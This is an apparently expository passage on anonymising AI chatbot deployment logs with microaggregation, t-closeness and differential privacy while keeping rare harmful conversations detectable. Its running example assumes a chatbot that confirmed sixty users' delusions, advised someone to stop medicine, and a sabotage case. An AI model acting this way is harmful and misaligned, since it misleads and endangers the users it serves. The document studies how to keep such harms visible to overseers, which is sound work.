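MDAV leaves room for improvement in larger datasets because it gives every group exactly k members, except perhaps the last. If a pattern has 15 cases and k is 10, MDAV can put ten of them together but must group the other five with different conversations. An algorithm that allows groups of up to 2k − 1 could keep all 15 together. Thaeter and Reischuk's algorithm ONA* starts from a variant of MDAV, then breaks up groups and moves records wherever this lowers the SSE. On five benchmark datasets, it reduced information loss by 11% on average compared with that variant.

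MDAV is also unstable. *Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) warns that changing a single record may lead to completely different groups. If the holder deletes one user and reruns MDAV, the new release may contain different averages for the same people, and anyone with both releases can compare them. The holder should form the groups once and store the assignment.

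### Group millions of records

MDAV's running time grows with n²/k, where n is the number of records, so doubling the size of the log quadruples the running time. Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues made MDAV about four times faster without meaningfully changing the groups, which is enough to offset one doubling of the log. Most of their improvements avoid repeated work. For example, the algorithm doesn't need to sort all records by distance to find the nearest k − 1.

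In Thaeter and Reischuk's tests on a desktop computer, ONA* took 101 seconds to group 30,000 records with 24 columns at k = 10. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so a million conversations would take around 31 hours. A company can wait that long once, but perhaps not for every combination of columns and weights it wants to try.

The alternative is to divide the log into blocks first and group the records within each block. Thaeter and Reischuk repeatedly cut the data in half at the median of the column with the largest variance, then run ONA* on each block. With blocks no larger than the square root of the number of records, grouping the 30,000 records took less than a second, and grouping a million should take a few minutes. On a three-column dataset of 48,842 people, the information loss at k = 10 rose only from 0.36% to 0.46%.

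Information loss is averaged over all records, so it is a poor measure of what happens to rare ones. In the example log, sixty records share a pattern. Dividing a million records into blocks of at most 1,000 takes ten rounds of halving, which produce 1,024 blocks. If the columns used for the cuts are unrelated to the pattern, each round separates the sixty about as randomly as a coin toss, and we can expect only one or two pairs to end up in the same block. The pattern is lost before the algorithm starts forming groups within the blocks, but the information loss barely changes.

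The holder can prevent this by first dividing the log by an attribute that keeps similar harms together, such as topic, and then cutting at medians only within each topic. For this log, it may also be reasonable to make no cuts and accept 31 hours of computing.

### Average columns separately or together

So far, each record has belonged to one group for all its columns. Defays and Anwar instead grouped and averaged each column separately, which left most of their nine companies with a unique combination of values. An example with six users and k = 3 shows how much accuracy this gains and how much protection it loses. The first number is a user's conversations per week, and the second is the average length of those conversations in messages.

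| User | Original | Averaged separately | Averaged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4.67 |
| B | 2 and 11 | 2 and 11 | 2 and 4.67 |
| C | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4.67 |
| D | 10 and 12 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 8.33 |
| E | 11 and 3 | 11 and 2 | 11 and 8.33 |
| F | 12 and 10 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 8.33 |

Averaging the columns separately loses only 3% of the information, while averaging them together loses 44%. But separate averaging leaves B as the only user with few, long conversations and E as the only one with many short ones, so an intruder who roughly knows their habits can pick them out. Averaging the columns together gives every user the same pair of values as two others.

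The protection weakens as the log grows. *Single-Ranking Micro-aggregation and Re-identification* (Winkler, 2002), a US Census Bureau report, describes how an intruder who has the original values can match them to the released ones. With k = 3, the first column narrows a released record to three candidates. The second almost always leaves only one, because two people who are neighbours in one column are rarely neighbours in an unrelated one. With 1,000 records and k = 3, the chance that another candidate also matches on the second column is about 0.4%. At k = 10 it is about 8%, and a third column reduces it to less than 0.1%. In a log of a million records, two columns bring it below 0.01%, even at k = 10.

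Winkler argues, without testing it in an experiment, that the attack would work even if the intruder's information is partly wrong, for instance if three out of ten values are off by 30%. The argument applies to columns with many different values, such as message counts, times and scores. The attack would work less well on a column like country, where thousands of users have the same value. Sánchez and colleagues also consider the risk of separate averaging unacceptably high. The holder should average the quasi-identifiers together and accept the higher loss.

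### Choose k

A larger k lowers the intruder's 1/k chance of picking the right record, but larger groups have to include less similar records. Thaeter and Reischuk's results for MDAV on three small benchmark datasets show how the two change together:

| k | Highest chance of a correct match | Loss, Census (13 columns) | Loss, Tarragona (13 columns) | Loss, EIA (11 columns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
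| 2 | 50% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.7% | 16.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.1% | 22.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 14.2% | 33.2% | 3.8% |

A k of 2 is also too low because either user in a pair can double the shared average, subtract their own value and learn the other's. With k = 3, two members would have to work together to learn the third's.

Statisticians have mostly used values of k between 3 and 10. According to Winkler, they often preferred 3 or 4, because analyses such as regressions could deteriorate severely as k approached 10. Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues used 10 in their tests and considered the distortion acceptable. The data may explain much of the difference. The three datasets in the table have between 834 and 4,092 records, so a record's tenth-nearest neighbour can be far away. In the dataset with 48,842 people and three columns, the loss at k = 10 was below 0.5% with both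 ONA* and the MDAV variant.

A deployment log with a million conversations and a few columns is more like that larger dataset. Most conversations have many close neighbours, so raising k from 3 to 10 barely changes the ordinary statistics. The old reason for preferring a small k is therefore weak here, but a larger k still dilutes rare cases. In the example with nine scores, the average of the group containing the 90 falls from 47 at k = 2 to 32.33 at k = 3 and 25 at k = 4.

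In the example log, a smaller k would mainly help the six patterns that have five records each. At k = 3, an algorithm with flexible group sizes could keep each pattern in a single group, since groups can hold up to 2k − 1 = 5 records, while MDAV would group three of the five and leave two over. But an intruder could then have a one-in-three chance of picking the right record. That risk may be tolerable for data about a company's research budget, but it is hard to defend for data about a person who stopped taking medicine on a chatbot's advice.

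For this log, k = 10 users per group is reasonable for any data that leave the company. If the patterns of five matter enough, the holder can prepare a second version with k = 3 for approved researchers in a secured environment. No outsider should receive both versions, because two sets of averages for the same people reveal more than either alone.

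## Measure what the averaging did to the rare cases

After forming the groups, the holder should check how many harmful conversations researchers can still find. Comparing means won't show this, because microaggregation is designed to change typical values the least and extreme values the most.

### How far an extreme value falls

Defays and Anwar suggest averaging extreme values more heavily, for instance by grouping companies above a certain turnover in fives and smaller ones in threes. In their innovation survey, averaging in groups of ten left one variable's mean at 272 but reduced its largest value from 177,183 to 103,871.

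A single extreme case can fall much further than that. Suppose one record has the value x and the other k − 1 members of its group have the average b. The average of the whole group is then

((k − 1)b + x) / k = b + (x − b)/k

A rare case averaged in a group of k records keeps only 1/k of its distance from the average of the others. The largest company's value in the survey fell by only 41% because its neighbours were large too. If its group had exactly ten members, the other nine averaged about 95,700. If those nine had been typical companies, each with a value of 272, the group average would have been about 18,000, a drop of 90%. The survey figures also come from averaging each column separately, which changes the data less than the joint grouping that a log requires.

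In the example with nine risk scores, the conversation that scored 90 is grouped with two that scored 3 and 4. Those two average 3.5, so the formula gives a group average of 3.5 + 86.5/3 = 32.33. An alarm set at 50 now misses the only harmful case, and one set at 30 catches it but flags all three conversations. A researcher also can't distinguish this group from one with scores of 31, 32 and 34, which has the same average and may contain nothing serious.

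The larger the group, the more averaging lowers a rare high score. A single score of 90 whose neighbours average 2 becomes 10.8 at k = 10 and 3.76 at k = 50. For a group containing one high score x, with neighbours averaging b, to reach an alarm level t, k can be at most (x − b)/(t − b). With an alarm at 30, the limit here is 88/28, or about 3.1, so a group can have at most three records. With an alarm at 50, the limit is below 2, so even groups of two would hide the case.

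The type of average matters too. For the scores 3, 4 and 90, the ordinary average is 32.33, the geometric mean is 10.3, and the median is 4, which shows no sign of the harmful case. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* (Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2026) used the geometric mean to anonymise 719,387 hospital stays with ARX, an open-source anonymisation tool. At k = 5, the mean length of stay fell from 6.52 days to about 4.7, and the standard deviation fell by two thirds. An ordinary average would have left the mean almost unchanged. The holder could also publish each group's range, such as "3 to 90", which would keep the alarm working but reveal one person's exact score.

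### Large patterns, small patterns and exact labels

In the example log of a million conversations, 60 of the 100 harmful ones share a pattern, 30 fall into six patterns of five, and ten resemble nothing else. The surviving share is the fraction of harmful conversations that end up in released groups where most members are harmful. The holder should always divide by all the harmful conversations in the log, even if the release covers only a sample, because otherwise discarding harmful cases would not lower the surviving share.

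For each kind of case, the table shows the average harm label of the groups that contain it. It assumes that the grouping keeps each pattern together, that groups can have up to 2k − 1 members, and that harmless conversations fill any remaining places.

| | Full log, k = 10 | Full log, k = 50 | 25% sample, k = 10 | 25% sample, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of sixty | 1 (six groups) | 1 (one group) | 1 (one group of about 15) | 0.3 |
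| Pattern of five | 0.5 | 0.1 | Mostly 0.1 or 0.2 | Mostly 0.02 or 0.04 |
| One-off case | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1, if sampled | 0.02, if sampled |
| Surviving share | 60% | 60% | About 15% | 0% |

At k = 50, the sixty-case pattern still fills a group in the full log, but researchers see one average instead of six and can no longer compare different versions of the pattern. MDAV would do worse because it makes groups of exactly k. It would put fifty of the cases in one group and the other ten in a group with forty harmless conversations, so the surviving share would be 50%.

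Sampling or a large k alone is tolerable for this pattern, but together they hide it. The 25% sample has about a 5% chance of including fewer than ten of the sixty, too few to fill a group even at k = 10. At k = 50, the expected fifteen make up less than a third of their group.

At k = 10, the patterns of five make up exactly half of their groups, which does not count as "most". At k = 9, they would make up five ninths, and the surviving share would rise from 60% to 90%, although the two releases would look nearly the same to a reader. The holder should therefore also report the full spread, such as how many harmful conversations are in groups with an average label above 0.9, from 0.5 to 0.9, and below 0.5.

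These figures are all best cases. If the grouping columns are unrelated to the harm, the surviving share is close to 0% in all four versions.

If the holder averages only the quasi-identifiers and publishes each conversation's own harm label, the count of harmful conversations is exact at any k, but the averaging still blurs the context of the harm.

Suppose the sixty delusion conversations average 40 messages and all others average 8. The holder groups conversations by country, hour and device, then averages the message counts within each group. If each harmful conversation is the only one in its group, its released length is 8 + 32/10 = 11.2 messages at k = 10 and 8.64 at k = 50. A researcher who compares harmful with harmless conversations then sees a difference of about three messages at k = 10 and less than one at k = 50, instead of 32.

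With enough cases, researchers could still detect a small difference, but averaging also makes each case less informative because it divides the difference by k and the random variation by only √k. For this kind of comparison, n harmful conversations in the release are roughly as informative as n/k in the original data. The sixty cases are then equivalent to six at k = 10 and about one at k = 50. In the 25% sample, they are equivalent to 1.5 and 0.3. The loss is smaller if message count is one of the grouping columns, because the conversations in each group then have similar lengths.

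In *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, Lin, Yang and Wang (2016) anonymized real reports of suspected drug side effects sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. They replaced each patient's age, weight and gender with broader categories shared by a group, but kept the labels, the drugs and reactions, exact. They then counted the reports that matched a known warning sign, strokes among adults taking the diabetes drug Avandia. At k = 20, their method usually left the count unchanged and never changed it by five or more.

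They also calculated a ratio that regulators use, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the same share for other drugs. The ratio changed by at most 1 in either direction. Lin and colleagues regard this as negligible, but a common threshold for a warning is a ratio of 2, so a change of 1 could create or remove a weak signal. The test was also easy, because the only blurred attribute was whether the patient was over 18, and broad age categories preserve that well. A harm concentrated among users aged 18 to 20 would have been a harder test.

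### Why the usual error measures miss the loss

Information loss is calculated over all records, so damage to a few rare ones hardly changes it. Suppose the risk scores in the example log have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and the 100 harmful conversations all score 90. If each one is grouped with nine ordinary conversations, its score falls to about 18, which is too low to trigger any reasonable alarm. Yet averaging all 100 this way adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the information loss, because the other 999,900 conversations account for nearly all of the variation.

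When every harmful conversation is grouped with nine harmless ones, averaging removes 90% of the harm label's variation (1 − 1/k for groups of k). This loss is obvious if the holder looks at the label by itself, but holders often report one figure for all columns. With ten equally scaled columns, that figure is the average of the ten losses. If the other nine columns lose 1% each, the overall loss is 9.9%, which is lower than the 14.2% that MDAV lost on the Census benchmark at the same k. The holder should therefore report the loss for each rare column separately, and for the harmful conversations as a group.

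Kamdje Wabo and colleagues measured a similar gap in their hospital data. At k = 5, ARX reported an information loss of 0.074 and blanked out the diagnosis and length of stay for 0.77% of the stays. This eliminated 38% of the 7,715 diagnosis codes. At k = 15, the reported loss was only 0.093, but 58% of the codes had disappeared. One rare infection lost 78% of its records.

Blanking, not averaging, removed the codes. A diagnosis code has no average, and the researchers had deliberately given ARX no broader categories to merge rare codes into. Averaging the lengths of stay instead made patients with the same diagnosis look alike. In the researchers' model, diagnosis accounted for 29% of the variation in length of stay before anonymisation and 83% after anonymisation at k = 5. Someone who saw only the anonymised data would conclude that diagnosis matters far more than it does. The ranking of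 diagnoses by length of stay hardly changed, so the data were still useful for some purposes.

The mean can stay almost the same even when less common cases are lost. *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility* (Pau, Bachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four providers' anonymisation methods on data from 315 breast cancer patients. One provider's method replaces each patient with an artificial one generated from that patient's nearest neighbours, which resembles microaggregation. The mean body mass index barely changed, from 25.85 to 25.58, but the share of patients with an index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, fell from 23.5% to 16.0%. Four drugs, each taken by only one patient, disappeared from the data.

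### Tests that reveal the loss

The most useful tests check whether researchers can still detect harm in the averaged deployment logs. Network security faced a similar problem when researchers wanted traffic logs that companies hesitated to share after several embarrassing releases. Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007), in *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, judged anonymised logs by how useful they remained for detecting attacks.

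The surviving share is the quickest measure to compute because the holder already has the labels and the list of groups. The holder should use only labels that a second check has confirmed, or groups of false alarms will count as surviving cases. The surviving share can also make a release look better than it is. If the harm label has a large weight in the grouping, the algorithm may put all 100 harmful conversations into ten groups of their own. The share would then be 100%, even if each group mixed delusions, medical advice and sabotage. The holder should therefore also check that each surviving group consists mainly of one pattern.

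This test requires harm labels, which don't exist for harms that nobody has noticed yet. The holder can test for those by planting known cases in a copy of the log. Staff write sets of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 60 conversations, each set with its own invented problem, and run the copy through the whole process. Someone who doesn't know the problems then searches the result. Some copies should contain no planted cases, to show how often the searcher reports a pattern that isn't there.

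A few precautions make the result more reliable:

- Planted conversations should vary as much as real ones. If a language model writes sixty versions of the same story, they may be so alike that any algorithm would group them together.
- The holder should repeat the test with different sets, because adding even one record can change MDAV's groups. If the searcher finds 20 out of 20 planted patterns of a given size, the true success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.
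- The copies with planted cases should never leave the company, since the invented harms would distort researchers' counts.

The most direct test is to run the researchers' own analysis on the original and altered data. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues, 2026) did this with a study of 1,727 patients who took one of two kinds of blood thinner together with another anti-clotting drug. The stricter anonymisation kept 64% of the records and changed the mean age by less than half a year. But the number of patients with major bleeding fell from 48 to 3, all in the same treatment group, so the two treatments could no longer be compared. A milder version, which protected only the attributes that an intruder might plausibly know, kept 77% of the records and 19 of the 48 bleeding cases.

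Holders need to decide how close the two results have to be. *The Costs of Anonymization*, which repeated published analyses of kidney patients at four levels of privacy, measured how far the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap works badly as a measure for rare events, because an interval based on very few cases is so wide that it overlaps with almost anything. In the stricter version of the blood thinner data, the estimated ratio of death rates between the two groups rose from 1.26 to 2.20, and its interval widened from 0.69–2.31 to 0.51–9.52. The new interval contains all of the old one, but it is also consistent with one treatment being nine times as deadly as the other.

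An overall score can also mislead if it includes many analyses that the anonymisation couldn't affect, because they raise the average without showing anything about the release. Two of the seven kidney analyses used only variables that the anonymisation had left alone, so their intervals overlapped completely. An analysis that still runs can give a different result. With the nearest-neighbour method, Pau and colleagues could run all 87 of their analyses and calculations, but only 63% of the 76 results they checked for accuracy were similar to the originals.

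Outside researchers can't make this comparison alone because they don't have the original data. They can develop their analysis on the release and send the code to the data holder, who runs it on both versions and reports the differences. Halilovic and colleagues recommend checking results against the original data whenever possible. Before the researchers and the data holder test a rare harm, they should agree on what counts as failure, such as an estimated rate off by more than a factor of two.

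### Outliers that no group can hide

Research on anonymisation often treats outliers as a nuisance. In *Hybrid Microaggregation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, Abidi, Ben Yahia and Perera (2018) group them with noisy data and say a good method should reduce the influence of both. Newer work on text takes a similar view. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a language model to rate the privacy of summaries, partly by whether they avoid details of rare records. A summary that mentioned the sabotage case would presumably get a worse rating than one that left it out.

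The simplest way to deal with outliers is to delete them. *Synthetic Data* (2020) notes that removing the most vulnerable records improves privacy but severely reduces the data's usefulness. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) found that deleting outliers did more damage than deleting the same proportion of records at random. The difference could be extreme in a safety log. A random 25% sample of the example log keeps about 25 of the 100 harmful conversations, while a filter that removes unusual conversations might keep none of the ten one-off cases.

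Some systems leave outliers out of the groups instead. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025) examines a method in ARX that collects the records that fit no group and replaces their values with the full range of the data, so readers learn only that such records exist. Microaggregation keeps outliers in ordinary groups, which at least distorts the other records in those groups less than replacing values with ranges would. Soria-Comas and colleagues point out that an outlier makes such ranges very coarse. In the group with the 90, the 3 and the 4 would both become "3 to 90".

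Another approach is to group outliers with each other. *A New Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing Algorithm Utilizing Connectivity-Based Outlier Factor and Mondrian* (Kara and Eyüpoğlu, 2023) divides the data into groups, removes the outliers from each, and anonymises them as a separate dataset. On a standard dataset of 30,162 people, this preserved more information than the comparison methods. In the example log, the ten one-off cases could fill their own group at k = 10, which would raise the surviving share from 60% to 70%. But the group's average hour and length would describe none of them, and researchers would learn only that ten unusual harmful conversations exist.

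Kara and Eyüpoğlu also show how a group can fail to hide an outlier. Suppose three people aged 20 to 25 have incomes of 10,000, 30,000 and 500,000. An intruder who knows that the target is a rich young person can pick out the third record, even though all three show the same age range. An intruder who knows that a particular user had an extreme conversation could do the same with a log that publishes exact risk scores.

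*Hiding Distinguished Ones into Crowd* distinguishes local outliers, which some group can hide, from global outliers, which no group can. In the example with nine scores, the 90 behaves like a global outlier. Any group of three that contains it averages more than 30, and no group without it can average more than 3.33. Averaging hides which of the three conversations was harmful, but everyone can see that the group is unusual.

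An intruder can then use the dilution formula in reverse:

x = b + k(average − b)

Defays and Anwar point out that an intruder may be able to work out k by counting records with identical values. If the intruder guesses that the other two scores average about 3.5, the formula gives 3.5 + 3 × 28.83, or 90. A researcher can do the same calculation but can't rule out a group made up of a 31, a 32 and a 34. An intruder who already knows that one member had an extreme conversation can rule that out, and can therefore learn more from the average than the researcher can.

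Wang and Liu call this kind of inference a distinguishability-based attack. A later paper, *Hiding outliers into crowd* (2015), shows that neither k-anonymity nor ℓ-diversity prevents it. ℓ-diversity requires each group to contain a variety of confidential values.

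## Protect the harm label and count the cost

As in the hospital example, k-anonymity does not prevent attribute disclosure when everyone in a group has the same confidential value. In a safety release, this problem affects all the groups that best preserve a harm pattern.

### When a whole group has the same label

In the example log, the chatbot confirmed the delusions of sixty users. These users can fill six groups of ten in which everyone has the harm label. If a manager knows an employee's country, device and usual hours, and only one of these groups fits, the manager can't tell which of the ten records is the employee's but still learns that the employee had a harmful conversation.

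The surviving share therefore measures how exposed people are as well as how useful the data is. If someone can place a person in a group that counts as surviving and guesses that the person's conversation was harmful, they will be right more often than not.

This risk is greater when an intruder can easily place someone in a group. If the holder groups mainly by topic, the members of a group may have little else in common. The group's average hour and message count may then describe none of them, which would make it harder to place someone. The risk is greatest when the harm correlates with the quasi-identifiers, for instance when all ten users write at night from the same small country.

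Deleting the harm label from the release may not hide it. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out that sensitive attributes often correlate with harmless-looking ones, so an attacker can infer the sensitive ones from the rest. A topic left in the release, such as "being watched by neighbours", reveals nearly as much as the label did.

### Require different labels in each group

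The oldest remedy is l-diversity, which requires each confidential attribute to have at least l "well-represented" values in every group. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* gives two readings of "well-represented". The values may only have to be different, or they may have to be spread evenly enough to pass a threshold for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is.

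Neither reading works well for a rare yes/no label. The label has only two values, so l can be at most 2. Taken literally, 2-diversity would require a harmful conversation in every group. The example log has 100 harmful conversations, so it could have at most 100 groups, averaging at least 10,000 conversations each. If the holder applied the rule only to groups that contain a harmful conversation, and the values only had to differ, a group with nine harmful conversations and one harmless one would pass. An intruder would then be 90% sure that any given conversation in that group was harmful.

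The entropy reading favours groups that are half harmful and half harmless. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* shows why this can backfire, using a disease that 1% of patients have. A group split evenly between positive and negative patients is ideal by this standard, but it raises each member's apparent chance of having the disease from 1% to 50%. In the example log, each pattern of five forms such a group at k = 10, which raises an intruder's estimate for each member from 0.01% to 50%, a 5,000-fold increase.

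Risk scores can reveal sensitive information even when every score in a group is different. If a group's scores are 88, 90, 91 and 93, an intruder learns that every member had an alarming conversation.

### Limit how far a group can differ from the log

t-closeness compares each group with the whole dataset. The distribution of the confidential attribute in a group may differ from its distribution in the full data by at most t. Soria-Comas and colleagues measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of records moved times how far they move. For a yes/no label this reduces to

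distance = |harm rate in the group − harm rate in the log|.

A group's harm rate may therefore exceed the overall rate, which is 0.0001 in the example log, by at most t. With t = 0.1, a group of ten may contain one harmful conversation, because the difference of 0.0999 is just under the limit. Two would raise the difference to 0.1999, which is over the limit. The sixty harmful conversations that form a pattern must then be spread over sixty groups of ten. Each of these groups looks like a group with a one-off case, so the surviving share falls from 60% to 0%.

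The holder could instead keep the pattern together in a much larger group:

| t | Harmful conversations allowed in a group of ten | Smallest group that can hold all sixty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 5,941 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 67 |

Researchers would notice a group of 600 with a harm rate of 10%, since that is a thousand times the normal rate. But 540 of its members are harmless, so researchers could learn little about the delusion cases from the group's average length and hour. A group can be mostly harmful only if t is above 0.5, and at that level t-closeness does little to protect the people in it.

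Even t = 0.1 allows an intruder's suspicion to rise from 0.01% to 10%, because the limit is an absolute difference. A holder who wanted to limit the increase to a factor of ten would need t = 0.0009, and would have to put each harmful conversation in a group of at least 1,000.

Soria-Comas and colleagues adapt microaggregation to t-closeness in three ways. The simplest runs MDAV as usual, then repeatedly merges the group that differs most from the full data with the group whose quasi-identifiers are closest, until every group is within t. Another checks each group while forming it and swaps members for other nearby records if that brings the group closer to the overall distribution.

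Their best algorithm sorts all records by the confidential attribute, cuts the list into k layers of equal size, and builds each group by taking one record from every layer, choosing records with similar quasi-identifiers. Each group therefore contains a spread of low, middle and high values of the confidential attribute. If t is too strict for groups of k records, the algorithm calculates in advance the larger group size it needs.

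They tested the algorithms on 1,080 census records, with income tax as the confidential attribute. The table shows the average group size when the holder asked for k = 10:

| Method | t = 0.01 | t = 0.05 | t = 0.09 | t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging afterwards | 1,080 | 1,080 | 270 | 24 |
| Swapping members | 108 | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Drawing from layers | 49 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Merging put the entire dataset into one group at the two strictest settings. Drawing from layers distorted the data least for a given t. The values of t here are based on distances between ranked tax amounts, so they are not comparable with those for a yes/no label.

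The layers work very badly for rare harms, though. Suppose the holder sorts the million conversations by risk score and cuts them into ten layers of 100,000, and all 100 harmful conversations are in the top layer. Each group takes only one record from that layer, so no two harmful conversations can share a group, however similar they are. Merging could at least keep part of the pattern together in a large group.

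### Limit the effect of any one person

Differential privacy restricts how much one person's data can change the whole release, whatever an intruder already knows. Take two logs that differ in a single record, and let A be any set of possible outcomes. A method of producing releases is differentially private if

P(A with log 1) ≤ e^ε × P(A with log 2) + δ

for every such pair of logs and every A. In the original definition δ is 0. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by at most 2.72.

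The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. The typical size of the noise is the largest change that one record could make to the result, divided by ε. One record can change a count of harmful conversations by only 1, so at ε = 1 the noise is less than 3 in either direction 95% of the time, and a count of 60 would usually come out between 57 and 63. But one person's risk score could be anything from 0 to 100, so the typical noise on it would be 100 and the published score would be useless.

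The definition also limits how well anyone can detect a single case. Suppose a researcher runs some test on the release and raises an alarm if it suggests that the sabotage case is in the log. Let log 1 contain the sabotage conversation, and let log 2 have an ordinary conversation in its place. If A is the set of releases that trigger the alarm, its probability with log 1 is the true-positive rate and its probability with log 2 is the false-positive rate. So

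true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and 5% false positives, a test can catch at most 2.718 × 5% = 13.6% of such cases. A researcher who ignored the release and raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would catch 5% of them, so the release adds very little. This limit holds for every possible test, so it hides the case from researchers as much as it protects the user from intruders.

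Applying the definition to the releases that don't trigger the alarm gives another limit, which matters when ε is large (here with δ = 0):

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate).

Both limits loosen quickly when a pattern involves several people. To get from a log without the pattern to one with it, we can replace one record at a time, and each replacement can multiply the probability by e^ε. For a pattern of g people, gε therefore takes the place of ε. With 5% false positives, the lower of the two limits is:

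| People in the pattern | Highest true-positive rate, ε = 0.1 | Highest true-positive rate, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | above 99.9% |
| 60 | 99.8% | above 99.9% |

These are ceilings, and a real release may do worse. A noisy count at ε = 1 reaches the ceiling for one or two people and detects a pattern of five about 97% of the time, but this requires the holder to know what to count and to use all of ε on that count. If the holder divides ε = 1 equally among ten statistics, each gets 0.1, and the middle column applies to any test that uses only one of them.

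The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each record is one conversation and a user had ten conversations, the row for ten people describes how well an intruder could detect that user. To protect people, the holder has to treat everything one user wrote as a single record.

### Average first, then add noise

Publishing whole records with differential privacy requires a lot of noise, and microaggregation can reduce the amount needed. If a value can range over 100 points, changing one record moves the average of a group of ten by at most 10 points, as long as the other nine members stay the same.

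With MDAV, changing one record can rearrange all the groups. Soria Comas's doctoral thesis, *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013), therefore fixes the order of the records in advance. The simplest version sorts all records by their distance from a fixed point at the edge of the possible values, then cuts the sorted list into groups of k. Changing one record then replaces at most one member of each group. The records within each group are less alike than with MDAV, so the averages are less accurate even before noise is added.

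Soria Comas tested this on four income and tax columns of the 1,080 census records, and on the occupation and native country of 30,162 people in the Adult dataset. At ε = 1 and k = 30, averaging before adding noise cut the error by a factor of 9.9 on the census data and 3.3 on Adult, compared with adding noise alone. The error was still larger than with ordinary MDAV at the same k, by a factor of 1.5 on the census data and 4 on Adult. But an intruder with the original census data could correctly match only about 1% of the records, compared with 3.3% for MDAV. At ε = 0.1, Soria Comas found the data hardly useful even with averaging.

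The gain on the census data is probably overstated. The thesis adds noise as if changing one record affected only one average. Sánchez and colleagues, including Soria Comas, later pointed out that it can affect all n/k averages, so the noise must be n/k times as large. Averaging then reduces the noise only if k is greater than the square root of n. For 1,080 records, k must be at least 33, so at k = 30 the noise should have been slightly larger than without averaging. For a million conversations, k would have to be above 1,000.

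Sánchez and colleagues get around this by averaging each column separately. In a single sorted column, a value that moves from one end to the other makes each group pass one value to its neighbour, and all the changes in the averages add up to at most the range divided by k. The columns share the total ε, so with m columns the typical noise on each is

m × range / (k × ε).

This is less than it would be without averaging whenever k is above 1. They tested the method on the same census data, this time protecting eight columns at ε = 1. At k = 2 the variance of the first column was about 24 times too large, but at k = 100 it was off by 38%.

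In a log with five columns, one of them a risk score from 0 to 100, the typical noise on a score at ε = 1 is 500 points without averaging, 50 at k = 10 and 0.5 at k = 1,000. Only the last is small enough to be usable. But if the 100 harmful conversations all score 90, at k = 1,000 they share a group with 900 others, and the group's average score is only a tenth as far from the average of those 900 as 90 is.

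The proof also seems to have a gap, because it covers the lists of averages but not which records share an average. Every record in a group receives the same noisy average, so readers can see which records were grouped together in each column. One person's data can change that grouping, and the noise doesn't hide the change. A holder should get the proof checked before promising differential privacy for whole records.

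Soria Comas aims only to preserve statistical information, and acknowledges that averaging first gives poor answers to questions that depend on specific individuals, so the method can't be used for one-off cases.

### Two schools of privacy research

Researchers disagree about which kind of protection to trust. Josep Domingo-Ferrer's group, which did much of the work on microaggregation, defends k-anonymity and its extensions. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim (a co-inventor of differential privacy) argue that k-anonymity fails to give even the protection it was designed to give.

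In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) object mainly to using differential privacy outside the setting it was designed for, in which an analyst asks a database for statistics. They argue that releasing individual records contradicts the idea that no individual should make a noticeable difference. They also list cases in which companies kept their data usable by choosing a large ε. Apple reportedly used 6 on its computers and 14 on its phones, although a standard textbook recommends at most 1. The detection limit supports their concern about large values, because at ε = 6 and 5% false positives it allows a true-positive rate of 99.8% for a single person and so barely restricts detection.

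Repeated releases have the same effect, because their epsilons add up. A company that published data about the same users every week at ε = 1 would reach 52 in a year. Apple added up epsilons only for data collected on the same day, a practice Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider more harmful than the large epsilons themselves. They also warn about δ. In a log of a million users, a δ of one in a million would permit a method that publishes, on average, one user's complete record.

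Adding a lot of noise to released data can hide rare events. Facebook released data for social scientists in which the noise on event counts had a standard deviation of 200. With that much noise, nobody would find a pattern of sixty events.

*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds that other privacy models give a meaningful guarantee at any parameter setting. That is true of k-anonymity, since 1/k is a real limit whether k is 3 or 50. It is less true of t-closeness, which Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* also loses its meaning as t grows.

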